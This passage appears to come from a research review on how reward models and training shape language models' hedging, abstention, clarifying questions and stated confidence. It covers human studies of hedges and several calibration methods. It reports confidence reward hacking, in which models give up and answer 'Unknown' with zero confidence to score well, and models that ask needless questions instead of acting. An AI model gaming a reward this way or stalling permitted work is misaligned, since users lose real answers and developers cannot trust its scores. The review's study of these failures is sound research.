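They also found a likely source in the preference data. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question of any kind, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A reward model that learned only this difference would deduct about 0.29 points for a question. According to the odds formula, training at β = 0.1 would then cut the odds of asking by 94%. The Mistral model's odds of asking a follow-up question fell by only 24%, so either training stopped far short of the optimum or the preference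 did not carry over fully to counselling. The UltraFeedback percentages also include rhetorical questions and closing offers of more help, which raters may dislike for other reasons.

Instructions changed how often the model asked questions much more than DPO did. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge where appropriate, the share of its messages with follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human rate. Its agreement with people about when to ask improved far less. The model could clearly ask more often than it did in ordinary use, but choosing when to ask is harder.

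### Abstention and reasoning training

Tests of abstention give the clearest evidence that preference training does not generally suppress doubt. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no good direct answer. For example, a question about how much of a drug to give a dog includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. An AI judge decided whether each reply abstained, counting "I don't know", hedged answers, requests for clarification and corrections of false assumptions as abstention.

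Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, is useful here because its developers released a version from each stage of training. These are the shares of such questions on which each version abstained:

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| After DPO | 53% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 51% | 66% |

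DPO raised abstention by 10 points at both model sizes. The last stage rewarded the models for solving mathematics problems correctly and for following instructions that a program can check. It lowered abstention by 1 to 2 points, which is very little given that the judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

This doesn't contradict the tests on reward models, because the questions are different. A rater can easily see that "Leopards don't have wings" is the best reply to a question about how fast winged leopards fly, but has to know the capital of Mauritania to see that "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott" is better than a confident wrong answer. Preference training could plausibly teach a model to spot questions with false premises while discouraging it from admitting uncertainty about valid ones.

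Tülu's training made abstention worse on questions with missing context, an exception to the improvement elsewhere. Abstention on these questions dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, which did not use preference scores. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions, so the models never saw examples of someone asking for the missing fact.

Reasoning training had a much larger effect. The abstention rate was 66% for Llama 3.3 70B and 46% for a version fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. It was 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 43% for a reasoning model called s1.1, making the average drop 24 points. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

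The likely cause is that the two models' training material came from problems with one right answer, where a model can earn credit by guessing but not by abstaining. The models learned by imitating worked solutions, however, so the experiment does not directly measure the effect of rewarding a model for matching an answer key. OpenAI's o1, which is also a reasoning model, abstained on 66% of the questions, close to the rate of the best models without reasoning training.

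### How often current models hedge, abstain and ask

Models express doubt much more often when the prompt offers it as an option. Without that option, they mostly answer directly. Su and Cardie found that typically more than 95% of replies to short factual questions contained an answer, and almost none were refusals. However, the newest models they tested date from 2025. The error rates that *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reported for hedged and unhedged answers imply that the models it tested hedged about 17% of the time.

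Models from the second half of 2026 sometimes make the opposite mistake and ask questions when they should act. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,320 small planning tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group or scheduling a meeting. In each one the model had to act, ask a question, or propose relaxing a constraint that made the task impossible. Acting was right in half of the tasks, sometimes because the missing information made no difference. For example, the model has no reason to ask which of two features the group values more if the same apartment is best either way.

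GPT-6 Astra got 92.6% of these decisions right. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on the half of the tasks where it should simply have acted, as were 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 errors. GPT-6 Astra failed to act on about 14% of those tasks and Claude 5 Sonnet on about 22%, but they mishandled only about 1% and 4%, respectively, of the tasks that called for a question or a changed constraint.

The wording of the task also mattered. Li and colleagues tested pairs of similar tasks, one calling for action and the other for an intervention. Spelling out what the response had to contain raised the share of pairs that GPT-6 Astra got completely right from 76.7% to 98.3%. If instructions can shift a model's preference for asking or acting this much, training can't have fixed that preference.

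Cheaper models did worse on a legal test where it was harder to notice that the right answer was missing. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several statements described what an earlier case had decided. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, he replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct. Six language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, still picked a statement for 38% to 86% of those passages. When the right statement was available, they wrongly chose "none of these" less than 8% of the time.

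Both tests explicitly listed the cautious choice, so the available options alone don't explain why one set of models was too cautious and the other too bold. The models differ in strength, and Demir ran his at their lowest reasoning settings. The tasks also differ, since in the planning tasks models are told what is undecided, while in the legal test they have to notice that a plausible statement is wrong. Current models may readily express doubt when the prompt points out a reason for it, but be much less ready to discover one themselves.

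Neither test measures what an assistant does in ordinary chat, where nobody tells it that it can ask a question or abstain. There seems to be no published count of how often the leading assistants of late 2026 hedge or ask clarifying questions unprompted.

### How much the scores explain

The best causal evidence is for stated confidence. Leng and colleagues repeated the run that scored confidence ratings, using the same prompts but a reward model retrained to favour low ratings on poor replies. On professional-knowledge exam questions answered directly, the Llama 3 policy's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.385 with the retrained reward model and 0.495 with the ordinary one. The reward model was the only intended difference, so it is the most likely cause of the extra overconfidence.

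No comparable experiment exists for verbal hedges. Fein and colleagues trained no policies, and they note that the starting model, algorithm and sampling method could matter as well as the reward model's bias. Zhou and colleagues' comparison fits the prediction, but it involves a handful of models from 2023 and earlier whose training also differed in other ways.

Developers can also train models to express doubt. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for declining unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing. On the paper's own test, the model handled such questions better overall than every other model compared, including larger ones, and it also improved on two benchmarks not used in training. Even a little of this training could offset a reward model's penalty for doubt, and an outsider who saw only the finished assistant would not know about the penalty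 or the training.

This makes it risky to infer the reward model's scores from the assistant's behaviour. An assistant that rarely hedges may have learned this from a biased reward model, from fine-tuning examples written in a confident style, or from problems graded only on the final answer. To isolate the reward model's effect, a researcher could train two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one on an ordinary reward model and one on a version with the hedging penalty removed, and compare how often each copy hedges at a given level of accuracy. Fein and colleagues have published code for such a correction, so most of the remaining work would be the two training runs.

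## What people gain and lose from hedges and clarifying questions

To test whether hedges and clarifying questions help people, researchers have given them an assistant's answers and recorded what they did next.

### Hedges that match the errors

Zhou and colleagues built a trivia game in which an assistant called Marvin replied to questions about the capitals of countries such as Palau and Vanuatu. Players could rely on Marvin's reply or look up the answer later.

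In a preliminary version, 25 people saw only the opening words of each reply, such as "I think it's", with no capital city named. They relied on plain statements and on openings with strengtheners nearly 90% of the time, but chose to look up the answer for about 90% of the hedged openings. Readers apparently take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, so an assistant that learns to drop its hedges will make its guesses sound reliable even if it never claims to be certain.

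The full game lasted 50 rounds, and players got feedback after each one. Each of the three settings had 25 new players. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When every right answer had a strengthener and every wrong one had a hedge, players made the correct choice 97% of the time.

In another setting, five of the first 20 replies were wrong but sounded certain. Players chose correctly in 76% of those early rounds and in only 86% of the last 30, although Marvin's wording was by then perfectly reliable. They also relied on 9% of the hedged answers, all of which were wrong, compared with 3% among people who had not seen wrong answers that sounded certain. In the remaining setting, five of the first 20 replies were right but hedged. Accuracy was lower at first, at 66%, but players then recovered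 fully, reaching 98%.

The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the worst-performing 20% of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably raised the accuracy figures. Marvin's hedges were also far more reliable than the real hedges in *Wrong with Confidence*, which barely predicted errors. People can evidently use reliable hedges, but current models may not produce them.

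### Hedges in the wrong places

The game's scoring makes it easy to work out what misplaced hedges cost. Suppose an assistant gets 60 out of 100 questions right, and its user relies on every unhedged answer and looks up every hedged one. Here are the results for some invented patterns of hedging:

| Hedges | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on | User's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 20 |
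| 50, mostly on wrong answers | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| 50, at random | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| On all 100 answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fifty hedges can double the user's score or halve it, depending on which answers they are attached to. Hedging every answer deserves a low rating because it is useless to this user, who still looks them all up.

But looking something up earns nothing in the game. Outside it, people who check may find a better answer, so even randomly placed hedges can help. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For two of the groups, half of the engine's answers had a hedge, regardless of whether the answer was right. The hedges were in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems")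 and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but").

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges was not statistically significant. Hedges could help here because the engine got only 50% of the questions right, while people who did their own research got 74%, so prompting people to check was likely to improve their answers. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of answers for which people reported searching the web from 23% to 34%.

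Checking also helps with wrong answers more than it hurts with right ones. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the engine was right, from 92.2% to 89.2%, but raised it by 8.4 points when the engine was wrong, from 43.6% to 52.0%. At these rates, a randomly placed hedge helps on average if the engine is right less than about 74% of the time, which is 8.4/(3.0 + 8.4). The same calculation for impersonal hedges gives about 57%. These cut-offs are rough because they come from an exploratory breakdown of the results, but they suggest that random hedges would make people less accurate if the engine were right 90% of the time.

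A later experiment, reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), varied where hedges appeared. The 210 participants saw recorded exchanges from a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 has to find it among 24 similar ones. They read the model's message and decided whether to accept its move, which was right only 36% of the time.

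| Model's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good decisions (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43% |
| Precise description of the piece added | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| Description, plus hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |

In the last column, a good decision means accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one. The column also accounts for how common each kind of move was.

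Well-placed hedges helped a lot, but the experimenters needed to know the correct answers to place them. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, barely more than the 64% of all moves that were wrong. People accepted only 49% of the right moves hedged by mistake, down from 87%. They accepted 62% of the wrong moves without a hedge, up from 56%, perhaps because the missing hedge reassured them. Overall, results with hedges based on the model's uncertainty did not differ statistically significantly from results with the description alone, so the experiment gives no good evidence that these hedges helped.

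The precise description expressed no doubt, yet it cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points. It identified the piece the model had chosen, so people could compare it with the one in the instruction. Specific claims are easier to check than vague ones, so it is more harmful for a reward model to favour vague replies.

### Disclaimers, highlights and long explanations

The general warning that AI can make mistakes is also a blanket hedge. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested such warnings on 500 people considering whether to use language models for health information. Learning about the risks lowered their trust but did not make them more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, and they did not become more confident either. The experiment measured how confident people felt about these decisions, so they might have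 made better decisions without feeling more confident. Still, a warning that is the same for every answer doesn't help people choose which answers to check.

More detailed warnings can also make people rely more on an AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that they became better at finding its errors. Marking uncertainty on relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, and they reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty cues. A hedge about a specific part of an answer may similarly lead people to assume the rest is reliable.

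Matching the wording to the model's confidence has had better results. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Their estimates improved when the explanations opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence, depending on the probability the model assigned to its answer, and they also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

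Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate, so a rater's confidence in a reply is poor evidence of its quality.

Words also mean different things to different readers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people differ widely in what they consider "very confident". Zhou and colleagues saw similar variation with phrases between certainty and doubt, which some players relied on and others did not. One fixed phrase will therefore make some readers check too much and others too little.

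### Why people like being asked

People often like clarifying questions when they experience the whole conversation. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was Google's standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version trained and prompted to ask for context. People rated the version that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. In separate interviews, participants valued such questions even when the questions delayed the answer by several turns.

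These results are much more favourable than those from preference datasets, where replies that asked questions did better in some cases and worse in others. This may be because the dataset raters judged single replies, while the participants judged complete conversations. But the version that asked questions also had a different layout, with its best answer so far in a side panel. Participants could read this answer while they supplied more details, which may have made the questions less annoying.

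The ratings don't show whether anyone received more accurate health information. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a review of research on search, describes a study of voice queries in which clarification improved people's experience even when the system performed no better. Satisfaction, or how people rate an exchange, can therefore rise without a better answer or decision.

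### When questions make people less careful

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how clarifying questions affect the way people check an answer. The study gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as buying earbuds or renting an apartment. Half answered two multiple-choice questions before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply straight away.

Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference the request didn't specify. One scenario involved buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether the participant wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

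Each participant saw three replies, two of which broke one requirement. For example, a reply might follow the participant's choice to fit the lock themselves but mention that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistake by checking the reply against them.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
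| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that the assistant understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Feeling a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Review time fell by 0.54 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Acceptance across all replies rose from 46% to 60%, or 0.38 standard deviations. Trust in the assistant did not change significantly, so a survey about trust would not have shown the change in behaviour.

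Participants who had answered questions were more willing to accept any reply, whether correct or faulty. They still told the two apart at least as well as participants who had not been asked questions. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty replies was 24 points with questions and 22 points without. Some of this extra willingness was justified, because their replies followed the preferences they had just stated, while the other group received options chosen at random. Participants asked for a different option on grounds of preference after 11% of replies with questions, compared with 19% without.

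Clarifying questions made people more likely to accept a faulty paragraph mainly when the questions concerned the same part of the decision as the mistake. In that case, people accepted the paragraph 72% of the time. When the questions concerned the other two parts, they accepted it 59% of the time, close to the 57% among people who had answered no questions. People correctly described the mistake in 23% of replies when it was near the topic of a question, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere.

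The smart lock example shows how this could happen. Someone who chose to fit the lock themselves sees that choice in the reply and may think the installation is settled, although the question was only about who would do it, not when. They may then miss that the bracket will arrive late. Nobody has discussed access for the neighbour who feeds the cat, so they may read that paragraph more closely and notice that the entry code expires too soon.

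Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question can make a topic feel settled, or that people check a paragraph less carefully when it follows their own choice. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because both apply to the same paragraphs. If the second is right, an assistant that remembered someone's preferences from an earlier conversation could have the same effect without asking anything.

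Faulty replies were equally common in both groups, so the questions could not prevent mistakes. In ordinary use, good questions might prevent enough mistakes to make up for people checking less. If people accept 52% of faulty replies when the assistant asks questions and 39% when it doesn't, the questions would have to reduce faulty replies by a quarter, for example from 20% of all replies to 15%, to keep people from accepting more of them overall.

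The decisions also had no real consequences, and people might check more carefully before spending their own money. But the planted mistakes were relatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error.

### Satisfaction and benefit in a score

In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges made people more accurate but less keen to use the system. Zheng and colleagues found that questions made people more satisfied but also more likely to accept a faulty plan. A score based on satisfaction would penalise the useful hedges and would not reflect the harm from the questions. Preference rankings probably have a similar weakness, because raters choose the reply they like better and seldom have to act on it.

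Counting how often users accept an answer would be no better, because a developer would see the rise from 46% to 60% as a success without noticing that users had accepted more faulty replies. Strict answer-key grading ignores hedges, so it gives no credit for one that helps the reader catch a mistake.

A score for careful reliance would rise when people accept right answers and when they reject or check wrong ones. Its designers would also have to decide how bad it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, questions raised acceptance of correct replies by 15 points and of faulty replies by 13. If both changes matter equally, the questions help on balance when more than 46% of replies are correct. If accepting a faulty reply is three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, that threshold rises to 72%.

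A model's accuracy affects the value of hedges and clarifying questions in opposite ways. Random hedges help most when the model's answers are often wrong, because they prompt people to check. People check less after a model asks a question, which does the least harm when its answers are usually right. A fixed bonus for either behaviour would therefore suit only some models.

Needless questions add an extra turn and, if Zheng and colleagues' result extends to them, may also make people less likely to notice a mistake in the answer. Users' ratings would not reflect this harm, since people who miss a mistake have no reason to mark the assistant down for it.

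## Making scores reward doubt only where it is warranted

To correct a bias against hedging, the score has to depend on whether the doubt is warranted, because a flat bonus for hedging would reward doubt about right answers as much as doubt about wrong ones. Researchers have tried to do this by retraining the reward model, editing how it represents hedging, and using an answer key to score the language model's stated confidence as well as its answer.

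### Retraining on high and low confidence

Leng and colleagues designed two repairs for training with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in their earlier runs. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. It starts with an ordinary reward model and a set of ranked pairs in which one reply is clearly better. As in their test for bias, each reply gets one copy with a high confidence rating and one with a low rating. Further training then minimises

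loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term shrinks as the reward model learns to score good replies higher when they express high confidence, and the second shrinks as it learns to score poor replies higher when they express low confidence. Neither term compares a good reply with a poor one, so the model has to retain its ability to tell them apart from its earlier training. It largely did, as its rankings of replies without confidence ratings hardly changed. On rejected replies, it switched from favouring high confidence to favouring low confidence.

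PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence rating from a reply, scores what remains, and calculates

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score without the rating, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w sets the strength of the adjustment. Δ is a running average of recent scores, which moves a tenth of the way towards the new average after each batch. A reply that scores above Δ earns more if it states high confidence, and one that scores below Δ earns more if it states low confidence. With w = 2, as in the experiments, and Δ = 0.5, the rewards look like this:

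| Reply | Score without rating | Reward at confidence 0.9 | Reward at confidence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.2 | 1.76 | 0.78 |
| Poor | −0.3 | −0.94 | 0.18 |

For the good reply at confidence 0.9, the sum is 1.2 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 1.76.

Here are the results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over the six sets of questions that it answered directly, without reasoning step by step:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
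|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without confidence ratings | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.55 |
| PPO with ratings scored by the ordinary reward model | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.54 |

Both repairs lowered the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On the chat test MT-Bench, PPO-M scored 8.05 out of 10 and PPO-C 7.87, compared with 8.00 for ordinary PPO. But the ratings still hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Most of the improvement in calibration probably came from lower ratings overall. Estimated average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) was nearly 100% with the ordinary reward model, 92% with PPO-M and 87% with PPO-C. On school mathematics, the PPO-C model got about 10% of the direct answers right but still stated roughly 90% confidence.

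The PPO-C formula may contribute to this. The reward is linear in s, so the best rating is always at one end of the scale, although a calibrated model would need many intermediate ratings. If a policy expects its reply to score even slightly above average, a rating of 10 out of 10 earns the most reward, and if it expects to score slightly below, a 0 does.

Neither method checks replies against correct answers, so both are easy to add to existing training, but they match confidence to reward rather than to truth. If the reward model scores a fluent falsehood highly, both methods teach the policy to state it with high confidence. PPO-C also compares scores across prompts, which is a problem because the Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the gap between two replies to the same prompt. A reward model may therefore give low scores to every reply about, say, tax law, and PPO-C would then teach low confidence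 on tax questions even when the answers were right.

An independent test found little benefit from PPO-M or PPO-C. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. A Llama 3 model with no calibration training had an ECE of 0.346, compared with 0.326 for PPO-M and 0.361 for PPO-C. The PPO-M and PPO-C models also answered fewer questions correctly, so differences between the underlying models may have affected the comparison.

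Leng and colleagues' version for DPO, called CDPO, adds the two PPO-M terms to the usual DPO loss. With Mistral 7B, CDPO lowered the average ECE over twelve tests from 0.36 to 0.22 and raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.63, while accuracy stayed at about 60%. Ordinary DPO on the same additional pairs, without confidence ratings, lowered the ECE to 0.28 and raised the AUROC only to 0.57. More than half of the reduction in ECE therefore came from the extra training data, but most of the gain in AUROC came from the confidence terms.

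### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. The correction changes the hidden state h, the list of numbers from which the reward model's final layer calculates the score:

1. Write each answer in a direct and a hedged version, and record the hidden state at the end of each.
2. Subtract the average hidden state of the direct versions from that of the hedged versions, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that separates hedged from direct answers.
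3. For every new reply, subtract the part of its hidden state that lies along p.

The formula for the last step is

h_new = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the reply lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove.

Suppose a direct answer lies 1 unit along p and its hedged version 3.5 units, and the final layer deducts 0.8 points per unit. The hedged version then scores 2 points lower. Setting α to 0.5 halves this penalty, and setting it to 1 removes it. At 1.5, the hedged version scores 1 point higher than the direct answer.

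Overcorrecting could produce a model that hedges everything. By the odds formula for training, a bonus of only 0.41 points for hedging at β = 0.1 would raise the share of hedged answers from 40% to 98%, whether or not doubt was warranted.

At α = 1, the average effect of a hedge on the score is zero over the examples used to find p. But hedged and direct answers also differ in other ways, so a hedge can still raise the score on one question and lower it on another. In Fein and colleagues' tests, all five corrected reward models generally preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and hedged answers where they had ranked the wrong answer higher. This is much closer to rewarding doubt only where it is warranted than a fixed penalty or bonus would be.

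The correction did not make the reward models worse at ordinary comparisons. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which covers chat, reasoning and safety, was 70.1% both before and after.

Stated confidence was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues found separate directions for "low", "medium" and "high" ratings and removed all three. They then repeated their earlier test of whether reward models prefer high ratings on the questions they get right, with these correlations:

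| Reward model | Uncorrected | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork's Qwen 8B but cut it by almost two-thirds for Skywork's Llama 8B. Fein and colleagues suggest that some reward models score high ratings more highly partly because they detect good answers, so removing the directions also removes useful information. Removal at half strength made none of the five models worse. A developer would still need questions with known answers to choose α for a new reward model.

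*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a later method, also selects which biases to correct. It learns a direction for each of several features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). It subtracts these directions from the weights of the final layer, which has the same effect on the score as changing the hidden state. For each feature, it uses the subtraction strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it picks the features that most affect the scores, without needing to know which replies people preferred.

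The version that combines several corrections raised the accuracy of five reward models on three tests of bias by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Policies trained with one corrected reward model were also less wordy and less sycophantic. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether those policies hedged more appropriately.

### When one bias replaces another

Removing a bias from the score does not remove the policy's incentive to find other ways of scoring well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with a common correction for long-windedness. They trained Llama 3.2 3B using Skywork's Llama 8B reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens in a reply. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points, the following changed:

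| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The correction worked on length, but the model became more confident as it became less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues note that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words.

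In the run without a length penalty, stated confidence stayed at the starting model's level, even though the same reward model had scored direct answers above hedged ones in nearly every comparison. A biased reward model evidently doesn't always make a policy overconfident, possibly because the training replies in this run rarely included a confidence rating. That would fit Leng and colleagues' finding that ratings rose most when the reward model scored them.

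No one has yet shown that removing a reward model's penalty on hedging creates another bias, but it could, for example by making the model favour long lists of caveats. The unchanged RewardBench 2 score does not rule this out, because the benchmark contains a fixed set of replies. A policy in training writes new ones, and training pushes it towards whatever the reward model overrates.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is a general limitation of such benchmarks. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction and benchmark data but start from different policies. Every possible benchmark score is identical in all four cases, but the results of training differ. In the first case, the correction succeeds cleanly. In the second, it improves the replies but shifts another bias. In the third, it shifts a bias without improving the replies, and in the fourth, it makes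 the replies worse. Knowing the true quality of every benchmark reply would not help to tell the cases apart.

They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none with enough evidence to certify a clean success. To test a correction, they recommend letting at least two different policies optimise against the corrected reward model, either by training briefly or by picking the highest-scoring of many replies. The tester then compares correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy with the results for the uncorrected model. For a correction to the hedging penalty, the most useful additional measure would be how often the policy hedges its right answers and how often it hedges its wrong ones.

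### Why a squared-error penalty rewards honesty

When a program can check the answer, training can compare stated confidence with the truth. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a method called RLCR, which gives the policy

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second part is the Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy from 1950. It makes a confident error expensive and a doubtful error cheap.

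Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² otherwise, which gives an average of

2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so honest confidence is the best report. With honest confidence the average reward is p², which rises with p. The policy therefore also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

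| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |

The RLCR reward can be derived from the exam scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which the penalty for a wrong answer rises with the confidence threshold. Suppose a model that states 70% confidence answers on every exam with a threshold below 70% and abstains on the rest. Averaging its exam scores over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 − t) on threshold t, gives exactly the RLCR reward. A single stated confidence therefore replaces many separate decisions about whether to abstain, and the developer doesn't have to pick one threshold.

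Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They also tested the models on six sets of questions of other kinds:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other questions | ECE on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
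| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy by less than one point. In a separate run on mathematics, its expected calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward, and accuracy was almost the same. On the other questions, where training barely changed accuracy, the correctness reward made calibration worse than the base model's. This supports the view that answer-key grading can itself cause overconfidence.

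The analysis of uncertainty that the RLCR model wrote before giving a rating accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Asking the correctness-only model for such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still achieved 0.09 without writing one.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

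### When giving up pays

If a reward gives too much weight to calibration, a model can score well without trying to answer correctly. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Under a squared-error penalty alone, it loses no points, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success and 60% stated confidence loses 0.24 points on average.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with various rewards on questions like those in the RLCR experiment. These are the accuracies by difficulty:

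| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty changes the average reward for an honest answer to 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%. Giving up earns zero, so it is the better choice when the model is more likely to be wrong than right. The logarithmic penalty makes giving up the better choice when p is below about 65%. In line with this, the largest relative losses were on hard questions. Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

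An incentive to give up does not always change a model's behaviour. Doubling the penalty hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. Tan and colleagues do not establish why. They show how to construct rewards that never favour giving up, including some that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. Models trained with these asymmetric rewards tended to be less overconfident, so a developer could choose a reward that encourages more caution for medical questions than for trivia.

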